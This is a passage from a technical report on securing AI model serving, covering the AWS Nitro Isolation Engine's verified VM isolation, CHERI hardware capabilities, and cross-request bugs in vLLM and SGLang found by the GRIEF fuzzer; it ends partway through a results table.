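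The first version would most likely be less finely divided than the four-component example. GPU drivers and inference engines such as vLLM are written for Linux, so an operator would probably keep both in one large virtual machine and move only the front end, the loader and a reply monitor into components that run directly on seL4. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the engine would then have access to the weights without having to manipulate the driver.

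A cloud provider could also use seL4 to isolate whole virtual machines from one another without changing customers' software. Neutrality is building a cloud platform, Atoll, that does this. Atoll extends seL4's proofs and hardware support so that customers with sensitive data can share ordinary servers, with a mathematical proof that their workloads are isolated. Amazon Web Services has applied the same idea in a much larger cloud with its own verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

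## The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine: a verified layer between virtual machines

A cloud provider usually rents out one physical server to several customers at once. Each customer, or tenant, gets a virtual machine (VM) that behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. If an attacker rents a VM on the same server as a model and finds a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that separates the VMs, they may be able to read the model's weights without attacking the model owner's software.

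In 2026 the hosting company Vercel confirmed a flaw of this kind in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026), the security researcher Paulos Yibelo could break out of a guest VM and take full control of the host. Yibelo has not yet published the method, and nobody has reported a real attack that uses it. The flaw shows how much depends on the hypervisor, although the escape did not go through the one made by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Vercel runs KVM itself on whole servers rented from AWS.

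### Two stages of address translation

On an Arm processor such as AWS's Graviton5, the hardware translates a program's memory addresses in two stages. The operating system inside the VM controls the stage-one tables, which turn a program's address into what that operating system treats as a physical address. The stage-two tables, which the VM does not control, turn that result into a real physical address.

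Suppose VMs A and B both use guest address 9000. The stage-two tables map that address to physical page 512 for A and page 871 for B. If page 512 holds model weights, B cannot read them because no entry in B's stage-two table leads to that page, and B cannot change this by editing its own stage-one tables. When a VM uses an address that has no stage-two entry, the processor blocks the access and transfers control to the software beneath the VM, an event Arm calls an abort.

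Memory isolation therefore depends on the stage-two tables having the right entries. In a conventional hypervisor, a lot of code can change those entries. KVM runs inside the Linux kernel, so a mistake in an unrelated driver can break isolation, and a proof of isolation would have to cover all of that code. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor, in service since 2017, is much smaller, but it also contains device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor's developers had not designed it for verification.

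### What AWS took away from the hypervisor

AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in 2026, together with Graviton5. The design follows the "separation kernel", an idea the computer scientist John Rushby named in 1981, in which one component enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves every other decision to the rest of the system.

The Nitro Hypervisor still determines which VMs to create, how much memory each one gets, and when each one runs or moves to another server. But it no longer has the privileges to carry out these decisions. According to Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine is a small component written in Rust that sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two tables. The hypervisor must request every operation that touches a guest through a small set of calls to the engine, known as hypercalls.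 Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the engine also mediates access to input-output devices and to the contents of a VM's processor registers. Access to registers matters because they can hold part of a decryption key when the hypervisor pauses a VM.

This design takes the hypervisor out of the trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can send the engine any request, but can't directly read or change a guest's memory. They can still interrupt the service, because the hypervisor can stop giving a VM processor time.

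### Assigning one page of memory

SeKVM, a research hypervisor from Columbia University, divides the work in much the same way as AWS, and its design shows what a component in the engine's position has to check. SeKVM records an owner for every physical page of memory. The example below is a simplified version of its method, in which the hypervisor tries to give VM B another page. AWS's code may differ in its details.

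The engine records owner(*p*) for each page *p*. The owner is the engine itself, a particular VM, or nobody, in which case the page is free. The engine maintains one rule:

If the stage-two table of VM *v* leads to page *p*, then owner(*p*) = *v*.

The hypervisor now asks the engine to place page *p* at address *a* of VM B. The engine proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that B exists and that address *a* is valid and not yet in use.
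2. It checks that *p* is ordinary memory and that it is free.
3. It removes any access the hypervisor has to *p* and erases the page.
4. It records B as the owner and writes the new entry into B's table.

If either check fails, the engine returns an error and changes nothing else. The following table shows how the engine would respond to a faulty or hostile hypervisor.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
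| Place a page with A's weights in B | Refused, because A owns the page |
| Place the page that stores B's stage-two table in B | Refused, because the engine owns it; B could otherwise give itself any page |
| Give a free page to A, then the same page to B | The second request fails, because A now owns the page |
| Take a page back from A and give it to B | Allowed if A no longer needs it, but the engine erases the page first |
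| Give a free page to the wrong customer's VM | Allowed, because the page contains no secret |

The rule is enough to separate the VMs' memory. If A and B could both reach page *p*, then owner(*p*) would have to be both A and B, but each page has only one owner. Assigning page *p* to B also preserves the rule. The page was free beforehand, so no VM's table led to it. Afterwards only B's table does, and B is the owner. A full proof must also show that every other operation preserves the rule.

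Taking a page back is harder because processors keep copies of recent translations to save time, and a copy can outlive the table entry it came from. The engine must delete the entry, clear the copies on every core, and only then erase the page and mark it as free. If it erased the page first, A could write to it again through an old copy, or later read what B had stored there. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes these stored translations in SeKVM's model of the hardware, so its proof covers mistakes of this kind.

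### What 330,000 lines of proof establish

AWS wrote its models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that seL4's developers also used. The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine and about 330,000 by its general release. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an article from the project, reports that an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. That makes it practical to recheck the proof whenever the code changes.

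To prove functional correctness, AWS gave each verified operation a contract with a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*. The proof shows that from every state that satisfies *P*, the operation finishes in a state that satisfies *Q*. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that requests to be switched on. It must already be running to make the request, so the engine returns the error code "AlreadyOn". The contract also requires that nothing else in the system changes, which rules out a version that returns the right error code but damages another VM's memory.

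To prove a contract, AWS computes the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code is certain to work, and then shows that *P* implies it. For example, an operation might add two numbers, *x* and *y*, and store the result in 8 bits, which can hold values up to 255. The weakest precondition is then *x* + *y* ≤ 255. If *P* limits each number to 100, their sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If *P* allows each number to reach 200, the proof fails, and the engineer has found a possible overflow.

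These contracts require every operation to terminate without runtime errors and to be memory safe, which rules out bugs such as writing past the end of a buffer. The specifications use separation logic, which describes regions of memory independently, so a proof about one region does not have to mention the others.

A separate integrity theorem states that an operation on one VM does not affect the private state of another. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, the property of the two-program machine at the start of this report. AWS states both properties for a high-level specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and uses refinement to connect it to the detailed contracts. An outside auditor should look closely at this connection, because ordinary refinement preserves integrity but can hide a leak. SeKVM's developers faced the same problem. In *A Secure and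 Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) built their proof out of "security-preserving layers" so that no step from the code up to the specification hid a leak.

AWS has not yet verified the whole engine. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, list what it covers: the core hypercalls for managing VMs, guest power management, various utility hypercalls, and part of the handling of aborts. AWS has yet to verify the management of PCI devices, which include most accelerators and network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a VM that a device needs attention. The abstract also describes the system as correct "for all operations", but this can only refer to the operations on that list.

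### Information that a guest gives away

A VM has to send network packets, use devices and signal the hypervisor when it needs to start another virtual processor. Declassification means deliberately allowing such information to leave a protected area. AWS's theorem guarantees confidentiality except for these permitted flows.

Suppose a VM holds model weights and uses a simulated serial port, a simple device for sending text one byte at a time. When the VM writes the number 7 to the port, the hypervisor must receive the 7 to simulate the device. It does not need the VM's other registers or memory, so the engine should pass on the 7 and hide everything else.

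To state this precisely, let *s* and *t* be two states of the machine that look the same to an observer outside the VM but contain different weights. Let *d*(*s*) be the information that the VM deliberately releases in the next step. The property is:

If *s* and *t* look the same, and *d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*), then step(*s*) and step(*t*) also look the same.

If the VM writes 7 in both cases, the observer learns nothing about the weights. If the VM instead writes the first byte of the weights to the port, *d*(*s*) and *d*(*t*) may differ, and the theorem then does not apply to that step. A compromised inference engine inside the VM could send out the whole model this way, one byte at a time, without violating the theorem.

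The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how much *d* includes. If AWS had classified a VM's entire memory as permitted output, the theorem would be true but worthless. Li and colleagues faced the same choice with SeKVM and used "data oracles" to mask the information a VM releases intentionally. Reviewers of such a proof should read the list of permitted flows before the proof itself.

### What AWS assumes

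According to Saidi, the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The engine is written in a restricted form of Rust that AWS calls μRust, which leaves out features that are hard to reason about. AWS defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL and proved its theorems about that definition. If the compiler produces machine code that behaves differently, the theorems do not apply to the running program. seL4's developers removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by also checking the compiled binary.

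The proof also relies on a specification of how Graviton5 behaves. To run conformance tests, AWS used Isabelle to generate executable code from its specifications. These tests can reveal a mismatch between a model and the real system, but they can't rule one out. If the chip failed to apply a stage-two entry under rare conditions, isolation would break even if the engine's code were correct.

The engine's theorems apply to a running server only if the firmware has started it correctly and loaded the genuine engine. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a separate controller that checks the system software each time a server starts. If the controller detects a change, it does not decrypt the remaining data, and AWS takes the server out of service. AWS has also applied formal methods to the controller's boot code, including the code built permanently into the chip. That work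 is separate from the engine's verification, and the operator has to rely on both.

Concurrency is a bigger issue for AWS than for seL4, whose proofs assume a single core. Graviton5 has 192 cores, and several may call the engine at once. If two cores both checked that page *p* was free before either recorded a new owner, the engine could give the same page to two VMs. Locks prevent this by making one core wait for the other. Mulligan reports that AWS used two further tools, Iris and Verus, to prove its locks and other coordination mechanisms correct. Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, describes Verus as a tool that automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification. Even with correct locks, the engine must take the right lock at the right time. Amazon Science leaves its explanation of how AWS reasons about concurrent code to later articles.

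AWS deals with side channels mainly through how it assigns hardware. A processor's cache makes recently used data faster to read, so a tenant who shares a cache with a VM may be able to infer from small delays which addresses the VM has used. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' instances never share the small, fast L1 and L2 caches or run threads side by side on the same core complex. This rules out attacks that depend on sharing those resources. But the cores of a server processor normally still share a larger cache and the connection to main memory, and these restrictions don't stop leaks through them.

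### Is it the first verified cloud hypervisor?

AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Researchers had verified hypervisors before, and Mulligan credits seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) surveys the earlier work. The Verisoft-XT project set out to verify Microsoft's commercial hypervisor, Hyper-V. CertiKOS, a research system, was compiled with CompCertX, a version of a verified compiler, so its developers, unlike AWS, did not have to assume that the compiler was correct. They also extended the system and its correctness proof to multicore processors.

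SeKVM is the closest precursor to the Nitro Isolation Engine. Li and colleagues started with KVM, an existing hypervisor that was far too large to verify. They moved the code that protects VMs into a small core and treated the rest of KVM and the Linux kernel as untrusted. They used the Coq proof checker to prove that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of VMs whatever the untrusted code does. AWS adopted the same basic division, but wrote its core in Rust and put it into commercial service.

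The engine is new in how it is deployed. It runs by default on every Graviton5 instance, and customers cannot switch it off. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, describes these as the first instances in a major public cloud with formally verified hypervisor *isolation* in production. That is more accurate than calling the hypervisor itself verified, because most of the Nitro Hypervisor remains unverified. The proof also covers only part of the engine, so the isolation claim holds only for the operations verified so far.

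Customers currently have to rely on AWS's own account for most of this. The company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, and has already published AutoCorrode, the general-purpose library the proofs rely on. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also cites an independent review by the security company NCC Group, but that review dates from 2023, before the engine's release. Even if an outside team could rerun the proof, it would still have to judge whether the proof's definitions match what customers mean by isolation.

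### The guarantee stops before the accelerator

The engine is available only on Graviton5 instances. The first of these, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose servers without AI accelerators. An operator could use one to run a small model on the CPU, or to host the gateway that receives users' prompts. The large models that attackers most want to steal run on servers with GPUs or similar chips, which the engine does not currently protect.

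AWS makes a broader claim about its older Nitro design, which gives the company's staff no way to log in to a server or read a customer's memory. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying that this protection covers all Nitro-based instances, including those with Nvidia GPUs or Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips. The claim rests on the system's architecture, outside review and contractual promises. It may well be true, but the theorem about Graviton5 does not prove it.

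Accelerators bypass the CPU's stage-two tables, so extending the theorem to them would require the engine to also control the IOMMU, which restricts their access to main memory. Other small hypervisors already do this. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that BlueRock added IOMMU support for AMD servers to its hypervisor, NOVA. NOVA can now block a device assigned to one VM from accessing other VMs' memory, with control over individual pages. BlueRock maintains formal specifications and proofs for NOVA, though the project is still experimental.

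The accelerator's own memory would remain a problem, because the chip's firmware and driver control much of what happens to the weights there. Before another tenant can use the chip, something has to erase that memory as reliably as the engine erases ordinary pages. A proof would have to cover the firmware and driver too, and chip makers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to write one.

The isolation engine also does not protect a VM from its own software. An attacker who takes over the inference engine can still reach any weights in the same VM. The isolation engine will keep the attacker out of neighbouring VMs, but it cannot distinguish the attacker's code from the program it replaced. Limiting the damage within a VM requires boundaries inside the program itself.

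## CHERI: capabilities enforced by the processor

Kernels and hypervisors isolate whole programs or virtual machines from one another. Inside a program, all the code shares the same memory, so a mistake in the function that reads a model file's header can expose the decryption key or another user's prompt. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have developed since about 2010, protects memory within a program. It extends a processor's instruction set so that the hardware checks every memory access against a capability. Atkins and Atkins, who are adapting seL4 to CHERI, consider the two complementary because seL4 stops processes from interfering with one another, while CHERI stops each process from misusing its own memory.

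### A model name that is too long

C and C++ programs find data in memory through pointers. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is only the address where an object starts. It does not record where the object ends or whether it still exists. A memory-safety bug lets a program use a pointer outside the bounds of its object or after freeing the object's memory.

Suppose a serving program copies a model's name from a file into a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1600 to 1615. The next eight bytes hold the address of the function that the program will call next. The file states the name's length, which the programmer forgot to check. An attacker supplies a file with a 24-byte name. The first 16 bytes fill the buffer, and the last eight replace the function's address. At the next call, the processor jumps to the address the attacker put in the file.

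This is a buffer overflow. The corresponding mistake when reading, an over-read, leaks data. Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026), in *CHERI-SIMT*, demonstrate one in a GPU program of a few lines, which reads one position past a variable and prints the secret stored next to it. Microsoft and Google attribute about 70 per cent of their security issues to memory-safety bugs, according to Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*

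### 128 bits and a hidden tag

CHERI replaces the 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit capability. Half of the capability is the address, and the other half holds the bounds of the memory it covers, permissions such as read, write and execute, and an object type. The bounds fit because CHERI compresses them, using a scheme that *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) compares to floating-point numbers. Compressed bounds are exact for small objects but approximate for large ones, so memory allocators have to leave some padding.

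A 129th bit, the tag, marks the capability as valid. The hardware keeps one tag for every 16 bytes of memory, where programs cannot address it. As Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* explains, any ordinary write to those 16 bytes clears the tag, so a program cannot forge a capability by writing its 128 bits. seL4 also prevents forgery, but it does so by keeping capabilities in kernel tables, whereas CHERI programs hold theirs directly.

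When a program accesses *n* bytes at address *a*, the processor checks that:

tag = 1, base ≤ *a*, *a* + *n* ≤ top, and the permissions include the operation

If any part of this is false, the processor raises an exception and blocks the access. In the example, the compiler gives the parser a capability for the buffer with base 1600 and top 1616.

| Step | Ordinary processor | CHERI processor |
|---|---|---|
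| Write bytes 1 to 16 of the name | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write byte 17 to address 1616 | Succeeds and starts to overwrite the function's address | Exception, because 1616 + 1 > 1616 |
| Call the function | Jumps to the attacker's address | The program never gets this far |

The tag protects the function pointer even when the bounds are too wide. By default, CHERI compilers set bounds around a whole data structure, not each field in it. If the buffer and the function pointer belong to one structure, the 17th byte is within bounds and the write succeeds. But the function pointer is itself a capability, so the write clears its tag and the call fails. The attacker could still overwrite a neighbouring field that holds plain data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Programmers can switch on bounds for individual fields, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured no extra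 overhead from this in their small tests, but it breaks some existing code.

An exception normally ends the program, so under CHERI an attempt to steal or alter data interrupts the service instead. An attacker who can repeatedly send the file that triggers the exception may be able to keep the service down.

### Shrinking but never growing

Code can derive a new capability from one it holds, but the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions. For example, a loader with a capability to read and write a 10-gigabyte file in memory can derive one that only reads the first 4,096 bytes, and code that receives the new capability cannot widen it. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) describes every capability on a machine as derived from the few that the firmware receives at startup.

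The property that makes this useful for security concerns the whole machine. Let *R*(*s*) be everything that the running code could access in state *s*, through capabilities in its registers and through any others it can reach by following those. After any number of steps to a state *s*′:

*R*(*s*′) ⊆ *R*(*s*)

CHERI's designers call this reachable capability monotonicity. It holds for any code, including code an attacker wrote, until control passes to other software with capabilities of its own, such as the operating system's exception handler.

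Testing can cover only some programs, so the designers proved the property with the Isabelle/HOL proof checker. *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* presents the proof for CHERI-MIPS, an early research version. A team from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI later did the same for Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. Both proofs use models of the complete instruction set, and the Morello model is a translation of Arm's own specification. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that tests generated from that model exposed several bugs in the specification and in implementations, but none that weakened the capability protections. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) adds a proof about encapsulation, which lets a component protect its private data from unknown code running beside it.

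These theorems describe the architecture, the rulebook that a chip is supposed to follow, and don't show that any particular chip follows it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) checked the circuit design of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small open-source processor from Microsoft, and found around 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. Verification found these bugs before manufacture, but a server processor is far more complicated than CHERIoT-Ibex. The theorems also leave out timing, and researchers have reproduced the Spectre attack on Morello. Spectre reads data through the side effects of a processor's guesses about what to execute next.

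As with seL4, somebody still has to distribute the capabilities correctly, and no proof about the architecture covers that.

### Confining a parser and a tokenizer

Monotonicity lets a programmer divide a large program into compartments, each made up of a piece of code and the capabilities it can reach. In a C++ serving program, the model-file parser and the tokenizer are good candidates for separate compartments because both process data that an attacker may have written, and neither needs much access.

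| Compartment | Capabilities it receives | What an attacker in control of it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model-file parser | Read the file's header; write a list of each layer's position and size | Falsify the list, or crash |
| Tokenizer | Read one prompt and the vocabulary; write that prompt's tokens | Read or alter that prompt, or crash |
| Rest of the program | Everything else, including weights and other users' prompts | Everything the whole program can do |

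The rest of the program still cannot trust the parser's list. If the list places a layer beyond the end of the file, the program's own capability for the file catches the error. But if the list swaps two layers, every access is within bounds and the model computes the wrong thing, so the operator also needs a signature on the file.

Operators can already get a similar separation by running the parser as its own process. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this adds overhead because processes share memory in whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and exchange data through messages. Compartments share one address space, so the program can pass a 200-byte prompt to the tokenizer by giving it a capability with 200-byte bounds. A programmer can also "seal" a capability so that its holder cannot use or change it without a matching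 key. One kind of sealed capability lets the tokenizer call the rest of the program only at a chosen entry point. *CAPIO* (2025) describes an existing example on Morello, in which Ferraro and colleagues separated a network stack from the application that uses it.

Guzairov and colleagues also tested whether such compartments can contain a library that is malicious from the start, for instance because somebody tampered with it before installation. The library could escape in both CheriBSD and Morello Linux, the two main operating systems for Morello. Flaws in the software that loads libraries gave it access to capabilities it should not have had, and other capabilities remained in memory that nobody had erased. In the demonstration, the library obtained a private key from the main program. The attack did not break monotonicity, because the software had left those capabilities within reach.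 For now, compartments seem to offer more convincing protection against a tokenizer that merely has bugs than against one an attacker fully controls.

### How many attacks it would stop

The best-known estimate comes from Microsoft, which reviewed past vulnerability reports in 2020. According to *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers* (Gao and Melham), Microsoft found that CHERI would have stopped 31 per cent automatically, and up to 67 per cent if programmers used its advanced features. *Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, 2022) quotes only the higher figure. The gap is large because much of the benefit depends on extra work by programmers and operating systems. Both figures are judgements about old bugs, and attackers would adapt to CHERI.

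Meignan--Masson and colleagues wrote small programs with typical bugs and ran each one 200 times on Morello and on a commercial server with Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). MTE gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and checks that any pointer used to access the block has the same tag. Two objects can have the same tag by chance, so MTE misses some errors. CHERI caught every overflow and out-of-bounds access, while MTE caught 89 per cent of the out-of-bounds accesses. At that rate an attacker would need about nine attempts on average to get past MTE, though each failed attempt would crash the program and might alert the operator. MTE's great advantage is that operators can buy it today, and it slowed most of the databases in the study by less than 10 per cent.

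### Porting and speed

Most C and C++ code needs few changes. Meignan--Masson and colleagues added 140 lines and removed 33 to port Redis, a database of 281,000 lines, and added 35 and removed 3 to port SQLite. The usual problem is code that stores a pointer as an ordinary integer, which loses the tag. But line counts can understate the difficulty. The team could not port MySQL because they had no suitable CHERI version of the encryption library OpenSSL, and they got DuckDB to run only simple queries. All the libraries a program uses also need recompiling.

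A program that compiles for CHERI may still not be well protected. Many fast programs reserve one large region of memory and divide it up themselves. They hold a single capability for the whole region, so its parts are not protected from one another until a programmer adds code to give each part a narrower capability.

*Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) measured the slowdown for 20 programs on Morello, including llama.cpp, an inference engine written in C++. Llama.cpp ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the CPU, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply.

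| Program | Without CHERI pointers | With CHERI pointers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, generating text | 477.9 s | 484.1 s | +1.3% |
| llama.cpp, multiplying matrices | 126.3 s | 124.6 s | −1.3% |
| SQLite, database | 18.2 s | 29.3 s | +61% |
| QuickJS, JavaScript interpreter | 22.5 s | 59.9 s | +166% |

CHERI adds little overhead to inference because weights are long arrays of numbers, which it leaves unchanged. Capabilities made up 0.3 per cent of memory traffic in llama.cpp, compared with 60 per cent in the JavaScript interpreter QuickJS. CHERI doubles the size of pointers, so programs that consist largely of pointers fill the processor's caches sooner, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues saw memory use rise by up to 66 per cent. Servers that run much of their scheduling in Python may have similar overheads, since a Python interpreter also follows pointers constantly.

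The figures depend heavily on the test. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no measurable slowdown for SQLite with a different workload, 5 per cent for Redis, and 53 per cent for the data store LevelDB. The figures also depend on Morello, which Arm built quickly from an existing design. Its branch predictor does not track capability bounds, and a compiler setting that avoids this weakness cut the slowdown of one benchmark from 104 to 45 per cent. The software is also immature. Shaw (2026), in *CHERI performance*, reports that the company Codasip rewrote a basic function that finds the length of a string, making it six times faster on a long string. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, consider CHERI's effect on performance still understudied, and built a detailed simulator so that designers can test improvements without making a chip.

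### Bugs that remain

Bounds do not help when a program uses memory it has freed. Suppose the server frees the buffer with Alice's prompt but mistakenly keeps a capability to it, then puts Bob's prompt in the same place. The old capability and its bounds are still valid, and it now points to Bob's prompt. To prevent this "use-after-free", the operating system must quarantine freed memory, find all capabilities that point to it, and clear their tags before anyone can reuse the memory. CheriBSD does this, but Morello Linux does not.

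Uninitialised memory can also leak data. If Bob's program receives a buffer that still holds Alice's data, it can read that data without exceeding any bounds. Allocators can prevent this by filling memory with zeros.

CHERI cannot detect logic errors. A server that sends a reply to the wrong user uses valid capabilities for the wrong purpose. Bugs of this kind occur in serving software such as vLLM and SGLang.

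### Accelerators

Model weights are held mostly in accelerator memory, where a CHERI processor cannot protect them. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2025 that no modern accelerator supports CHERI natively. Morello only prevents attached devices from writing valid capabilities into main memory, which would let them forge access for programs on the CPU.

GPUs are a difficult case because they run so many threads. Nvidia's GA100 has room for more than 250,000, each with its own registers, and CHERI would double the size of those registers. Naylor and colleagues observed that threads running in lockstep usually hold capabilities with the same bounds and permissions, so the hardware can store that half of each capability once for the whole group. In their prototype, this reduced the extra register storage from 103 to 14 per cent, and they forecast 7 per cent with help from the compiler. Programs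 ran 1.6 per cent slower on average and needed no changes to their source code. The prototype is a 32-bit design with a single processor cluster, whereas the GA100 has 128, so the result shows that the idea is feasible but does not establish the storage and performance overhead in a data-centre GPU.

Cheng and colleagues instead put a checker between an unmodified accelerator and main memory. The CPU gives the checker the capabilities for each task, and the checker blocks any access outside them, with an average overhead of 1.4 per cent. An IOMMU, the usual mechanism, can only grant access in whole pages. The checker does not work for GPUs or Google's TPUs, which manage memory themselves, but Cheng and colleagues think it would suit simpler AI chips such as those from Cerebras and Tenstorrent. The design depends on the driver being trustworthy, but the driver was the hardest component to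 secure in the seL4 inference server.

### What is on sale

Nobody sells a server processor with CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes Morello as an experimental board made in limited numbers. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) says only that CHERI might later be included in Arm's architecture. Codasip licenses a 64-bit design that can run Linux, but in March 2026 the company was still measuring the design's speed on reprogrammable test hardware at 100 MHz, a small fraction of a server's clock rate. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company then sold its low-end processor business to concentrate on CHERI.

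CHERI is further along in small chips. SCI Semiconductor had its first ICENI microcontrollers made in late 2025, according to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025). It raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, plans optional CHERI support in its next chip, Earl Grey 2. Such a chip can check a computer's firmware when the computer starts, so CHERI could reach AI data centres in security chips long before it reaches the processors that run inference engines.

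A common standard would make a CHERI server chip more likely. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, has drafted a CHERI version. However, the specification still lists hypervisor support, which cloud providers need, as experimental.

### Rewriting the code in Rust

Operators can avoid many of the same bugs without new hardware by using a memory-safe language such as Rust. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could use freed memory, and adds bounds checks where it cannot tell in advance that an access is safe. Developers therefore find many mistakes before release that CHERI would reveal when the program crashed. Google has moved much of Android's new code to memory-safe languages, and memory-safety bugs fell from 76 per cent of Android's security issues in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Meignan--Masson and colleagues saw no comparable decline in the databases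 they studied, which consist mainly of C and C++.

The main argument against Rust is that millions of lines of highly optimised code would have to be rewritten. CHERI can also protect the older C libraries that Rust programs often call, and the sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks. Those checks can also be slow. Naylor and colleagues ported their GPU benchmarks to Rust and found them 34 per cent slower on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for CHERI, although their Rust version was experimental.

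For parsers and tokenizers, Rust is a better choice than CHERI today. These components are small and handle untrusted data, and Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer library is already written in Rust. The large C++ and GPU libraries that do the model's arithmetic are much harder to replace. They would benefit most from CHERI, but they run on accelerators that don't have it.

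## vLLM and SGLang: the unverified software that serves models

vLLM and SGLang are two of the most widely used open-source inference engines, and neither has a proof of correctness like seL4's. A verified kernel or hypervisor can limit what an engine can access outside its own memory, but the engine alone controls whose data goes into which calculation inside that memory.

### Many users in one batch

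To produce one token, an accelerator has to read a large part of the model's weights from its memory. If this takes 20 milliseconds, an engine that serves one user at a time produces 50 tokens per second. If the engine combines 32 requests into a batch, the accelerator can apply each weight it reads to all 32, and the total rises to 1,600 tokens per second, provided the accelerator can keep up with the extra arithmetic. Serving models without batching would be too expensive for most operators.

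A scheduler inside the engine picks the batch of requests to process at each step. New requests join while replies to others are still being generated, and users can cancel at any time, so the batch may change with every token.

The engine also divides the key-value cache, with its stored intermediate results, into blocks that each cover a fixed number of tokens, and keeps a table of blocks for each request. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. Engines let these requests share blocks, so that the accelerator doesn't have to compute the same values again. In this example, a block covers four tokens:

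| Request | Tokens 1 to 4 | Tokens 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Block 31 | Block 7 |
| Bob | Block 31 | Block 52 |

Alice's and Bob's prompts start with the same four tokens, so both requests use block 31. When Alice's request ends, the engine can free block 7 but has to keep block 31 for Bob. If it freed block 31 too early and gave it to Carol, Bob's next token would depend on Carol's prompt.

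seL4 could not prevent this mistake, because it treats the engine as one component that may read all of its own memory. CHERI would not catch it either if the engine reserved the whole cache as one region, since block 31 would be within bounds for every request. Compartments could confine the engine's tokenizer, but the batch exists to bring different users' data together.

An operator can restore the separation by running one engine per customer, each in its own virtual machine. Every engine then needs its own copy of the weights in accelerator memory, and a customer with little traffic can't fill a batch. A bank or government agency might pay for that, but a service with millions of individual users couldn't afford an engine for each one.

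The same program loads the weights, so an attacker who runs their own code inside it can reach both the weights and every user's prompts.

### How GRIEF searches for bugs between requests

Most tests of an inference engine send one request and check the reply, which misses errors like the one with block 31. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, present a tool from the University of Maryland called GRIEF that looks for them. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. GRIEF's inputs are traces, timed lists of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. It works in a loop:

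1. It builds a trace from synthetic prompts. It controls which prompts have the same opening, so it knows which requests should share cache blocks.
2. It alters the trace by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can fill the cache with one trace and then put it under pressure with another.
3. It runs the trace on a live server and looks for crashes, timeouts, slow replies, changed outputs and suspicious reuse of cache blocks.
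4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions.

The replay is necessary because a correct engine can give slightly different replies to the same prompt. GRIEF finds the first token where the two runs differ, *y* in the original and *y*′ in the replay, and uses the replay's probabilities to compute:

Δ = log *p*(*y*′) − log *p*(*y*)

If the model gave *y*′ a probability of 50 per cent and *y* 49 per cent, Δ is about 0.02, and GRIEF dismisses the case as a near-tie. If the probabilities were 99 per cent and 0.01 per cent, Δ is about 9.2, and a near-tie cannot explain the difference.

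### What it found

The paper, from May 2026, reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers had confirmed 10. Its breakdown by type covers 13 of them:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
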